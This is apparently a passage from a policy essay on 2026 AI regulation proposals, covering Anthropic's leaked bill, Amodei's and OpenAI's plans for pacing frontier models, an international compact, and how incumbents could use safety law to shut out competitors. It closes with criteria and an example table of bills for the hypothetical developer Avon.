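Anthropic has asked for binding law, though its proposals have varied. On October 16, Politico published a confidential bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Anthropic's bill would not have required evaluators to be licensed, would have let the government block a model only by proving an imminent catastrophic risk in court, and would have overridden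 some state laws. Anthropic replied that the bill's wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

Requiring proof of an imminent catastrophe seriously weakens a law meant for developers like Birch. Birch's model may be very dangerous, but Birch never assessed it, so the government would have little to show a court. A developer that tested carefully and found a danger would be easier to stop than one that never tested. A better law would let officials halt a release because the required assessment is missing, and lift the halt once the developer has completed the assessment and the results are acceptable.

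The standard does protect developers from officials who dislike them. Anthropic had reason to want that protection after it lost its newest models to a sudden order in June.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the September essay that called for an industry slowdown, Amodei (2026) proposes a broader plan with three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, coordination among democratic countries, and then coordination with authoritarian ones. Evaluators from organizations such as METR would have "employee-like access", check that the company keeps its safety commitments, and report incidents. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom bank regulators station inside banks. Anthropic adopted the first step at once and called on governments to require it of other companies.

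His follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes principles for legislation. Developers would assess each frontier model when they begin training it or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the models. A "speed limit" would keep AI from improving itself without human involvement, and the law would govern how fast capabilities advance across the industry. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that the government could block a release or a training run that posed an "unacceptable risk", through a defined process meant to prevent arbitrary decisions.

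These principles differ from the leaked bill on the points that critics attacked. Testers from outside government would need a licence, and the risk would not have to be imminent. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter commentary, adds that Amodei wants federal law mainly to set minimum standards that states can add to, and doesn't want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits. Parekh calls the combination close to "a license to train". However, an essay is much easier to revise than a bill, and legislators will need the exact wording.

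Amodei's main argument for compulsion is that "all it takes is the defection of one company" to endanger the public. If each of five developers independently has a 95% chance of keeping a voluntary commitment, the chance that at least one breaks it is about 23%.

Amodei also relies on what he calls a "race to the top". When a recruit joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and he reports that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This seems a good way to influence developers who compete for the same idealistic engineers, but it gives a developer that can hire everyone it needs without them no reason to change.

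Evaluators inside a company should make detection much more likely, which the table of fines suggests is very valuable. But officials also have to act on what evaluators find. After Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, the Federal Reserve's own review found that supervisors had identified some of the bank's weaknesses but had not done enough to make it fix them. An evaluator who finds that Birch skipped a test therefore needs an official to report to, and the official needs a deadline for acting.

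Anthropic has begun to follow some of its own proposals. It waits 14 days after training a model before letting it do research to improve future models, and it moved the training of its next model from November to January to work on security and alignment. These steps show that delays are possible, but Anthropic can drop them at any time.

### OpenAI's capability limits and Kaplan's answer

On November 30, the same day as Amodei's follow-up, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a different plan in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want evolving limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each limit.

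Their suggestion to use perplexity as a yardstick comes from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Perplexity measures how well a model, after its first stage of training, predicts the next fragment of a text. A perplexity of 2 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely fragments. Researchers usually report its logarithm, called the loss. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives OpenAI's loss as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and about 0.76 when its models began to resolve open problems in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1.

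Each developer would measure its own models, and OpenAI uses its own private code as the test text. If the agreed limit were a loss of 0.76 and Birch reported 0.78 on its own code, outsiders couldn't tell whether Birch complies with the limit or has unusually unpredictable code. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published his company's figures in reply, but noted that the two companies' scales are not comparable.

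Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the proposal and offers to work on shared measures. His more fundamental objection is that loss does not reflect the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for good answers. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss near 0.904 but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. If developers agreed to limit only the first stage, they would put more effort into the second, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous.

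Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* gives a rough estimate of the loophole. Downloadable models with the same perplexity still improved 52% as fast as the best downloadable models, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. If that holds for the leading companies, a limit on perplexity would at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure whether it does, and a limit would give developers more reason to look for improvements that don't lower perplexity.

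An outside evaluator could fix the first problem by testing every model on the same secret text. The second also requires other measurements, such as tests of what the finished model can do. Kaplan wants evaluators inside the companies, whereas The Rupture Brief found no outside verifier or government overseer in Altman and Brockman's essay. OpenAI did disclose in the essay that it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, at a "real competitive cost". That is some evidence of good faith, but Avon can't learn from it what would happen to a developer that passed a limit and kept going.

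### Rivals abroad and the Manchester Compact

A state can fine a foreign developer that has offices or paying customers in its territory, or bar it from the market. These penalties have little effect on a developer that has neither and lets anyone download its model for free.

The gap is large. Mills cites a finding by the research group Concordia AI that only five of ten leading Chinese developers published safety results with any release between July 2025 and June 2026. Chinese developers may have run tests they did not publish, and leaving results unpublished breaks a norm only if the norm required publication. Even so, a strict California law does nothing about a dangerous model that a company in another country gives away.

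Andy Burnham has indicated that international principles on AI should come before a British AI bill. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the UK Prime Minister's Office announced that he would seek a "Manchester Compact" on these principles during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI.

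Principles carry no penalties on their own, but they could help if each government wrote the same duty into its own law. A developer with an unassessed model would then be breaking the law wherever it was based. However, governments would be judging their own national champions, and might be as lenient as a company judging itself. It is therefore most important to get the compact's independent checks right, and inspectors from several countries would be harder for any one government to influence.

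Amodei would combine domestic regulation with controls on chip exports to China. These controls may have merits for national security, but they do not respond to a broken safety norm, because they would deny chips to a Chinese developer that published excellent assessments as well as to one that published none.

### Using safety law to keep competitors out

The economist Bruce Yandle observed in 1983 that Baptists and bootleggers both supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. The Baptists backed the laws on moral grounds, which made them respectable. The bootleggers backed them because they made money selling alcohol illegally while the shops were closed.

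Critics think that the largest AI developers play both parts. Aidan Gomez, who runs Cohere, a smaller AI company, replied to Amodei's September essay that the calls for safety look like a disguised scheme to let "market-dominant" companies write the rules. Mills also describes reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are planning a joint standards body, which some fear will exclude smaller developers and those that release their models openly. *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) notes that the big American companies are warning of danger just as cheaper Chinese models erode their commercial advantage. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial racing makes AI more dangerous, but objects that his company is currently winning the race and should not set the pace.

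The objection doesn't depend on anyone being insincere. Suppose a new law costs every developer $20 million a year. That is 0.2% of Avon's $10 billion revenue but half of a start-up's $40 million, and the start-up closes. If the start-up's low prices would have taken $50 million a year in profit from Avon, Avon is $30 million a year better off, even if the law prevents no harm. Avon can truthfully say that the law binds everyone equally and that it costs Avon $20 million. Its managers may believe what they say about safety, because people rarely look hard for flaws in arguments for laws they profit from.

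Incumbents also employ the experts whom legislators consult, and these experts recommend the tests they already know how to run. A start-up with a cheaper and better way of finding dangerous behaviour might then have to pay for the old tests as well. Over time, officials who deal mainly with three large companies may come to see the industry as those companies do. The public pays higher prices, has fewer developers to choose from, and depends on those few to be honest about their mistakes.

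This is a strong case against letting large developers write the law, but a much weaker one against having a law at all. A cheap model can help someone make a pathogen just as an expensive one can. Opponents of regulation have interests too. Cohere, for example, would save money if it had fewer tests to run. To find out whether closing the shops on Sundays reduces drunkenness, one has to look at the law's effects rather than at whether bootleggers support it, and the same is true of a law about AI.

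### Telling enforcement from exclusion

A rule that said "support any law that you sincerely believe makes people safer" would give biased companies too much room. The ideal code would need something more specific, which outsiders could check. Before backing a law, a developer could ask:

- Does the duty depend on how dangerous the model is, and not on who made it or how cheaply they sell it?
- Can a careful newcomer afford to comply?
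- Does the penalty end, or the company regain its place in the market, once it has put the violation right?
- Do the people who judge violations have no stake in any of the competitors?
- Would the law have caught the developer's own past lapses?

Imagine that Avon's lobbyists bring its managers four bills.

| Bill | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Raise SB 53's maximum fine to 3% of revenue | Support | It applies to Avon too, and smaller companies pay less |
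| Have the state assign auditors, paid from fees that rise with revenue | Support | Neither Avon nor Birch chooses its judge |
| License only developers with three years of published assessments | Oppose | A careful newcomer can't comply, whatever it spends |
| Ban all models that anyone can download | Oppose | It covers harmless models as well as dangerous ones |

The third bill shows why equal treatment is too weak a test. The bill applies the same condition to everyone, but Avon already has the three years it requires.

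Some laws are worth having even though they fail one test. Suppose a start-up has a model that is very good at cyberattacks, and can't afford the $50 million it would cost to protect the model from thieves. Using the earlier figures for an untested model, leaving the start-up alone would lead to 200 expected deaths. The start-up should not release the model unprotected just because protection is expensive. But Avon should then support cheaper ways to comply, such as a secure state-run data centre that small developers can rent. If Avon opposes the data centre, others can fairly suspect that it wanted the start-up gone.

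### What Avon should support

Avon should back the first two bills in its own name, disclose what it expects to gain from them, and publish any wording it sends to legislators. Companies often circulate drafts privately, but Anthropic's critics could point out the flaws in its bill only after somebody leaked it.

Avon should also ask for the audit that the second bill would require before the bill passes. It could pay the fee to a university or a court-appointed trustee, let them choose the auditor, and publish the findings even if embarrassing. If the auditor discovers that last year's late assessment was one of several, Birch's lawyers could use that against Avon, but legislators would also have better evidence about audits than any testimony could give them.

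The new laws should take effect for Avon's and Birch's next models on the same day. They should not raise the fine for the assessment Birch already skipped, because Birch couldn't have known about a penalty that did not yet exist. For that violation, the Attorney General can use only SB 53's $1 million penalty and any other laws Birch may have broken.
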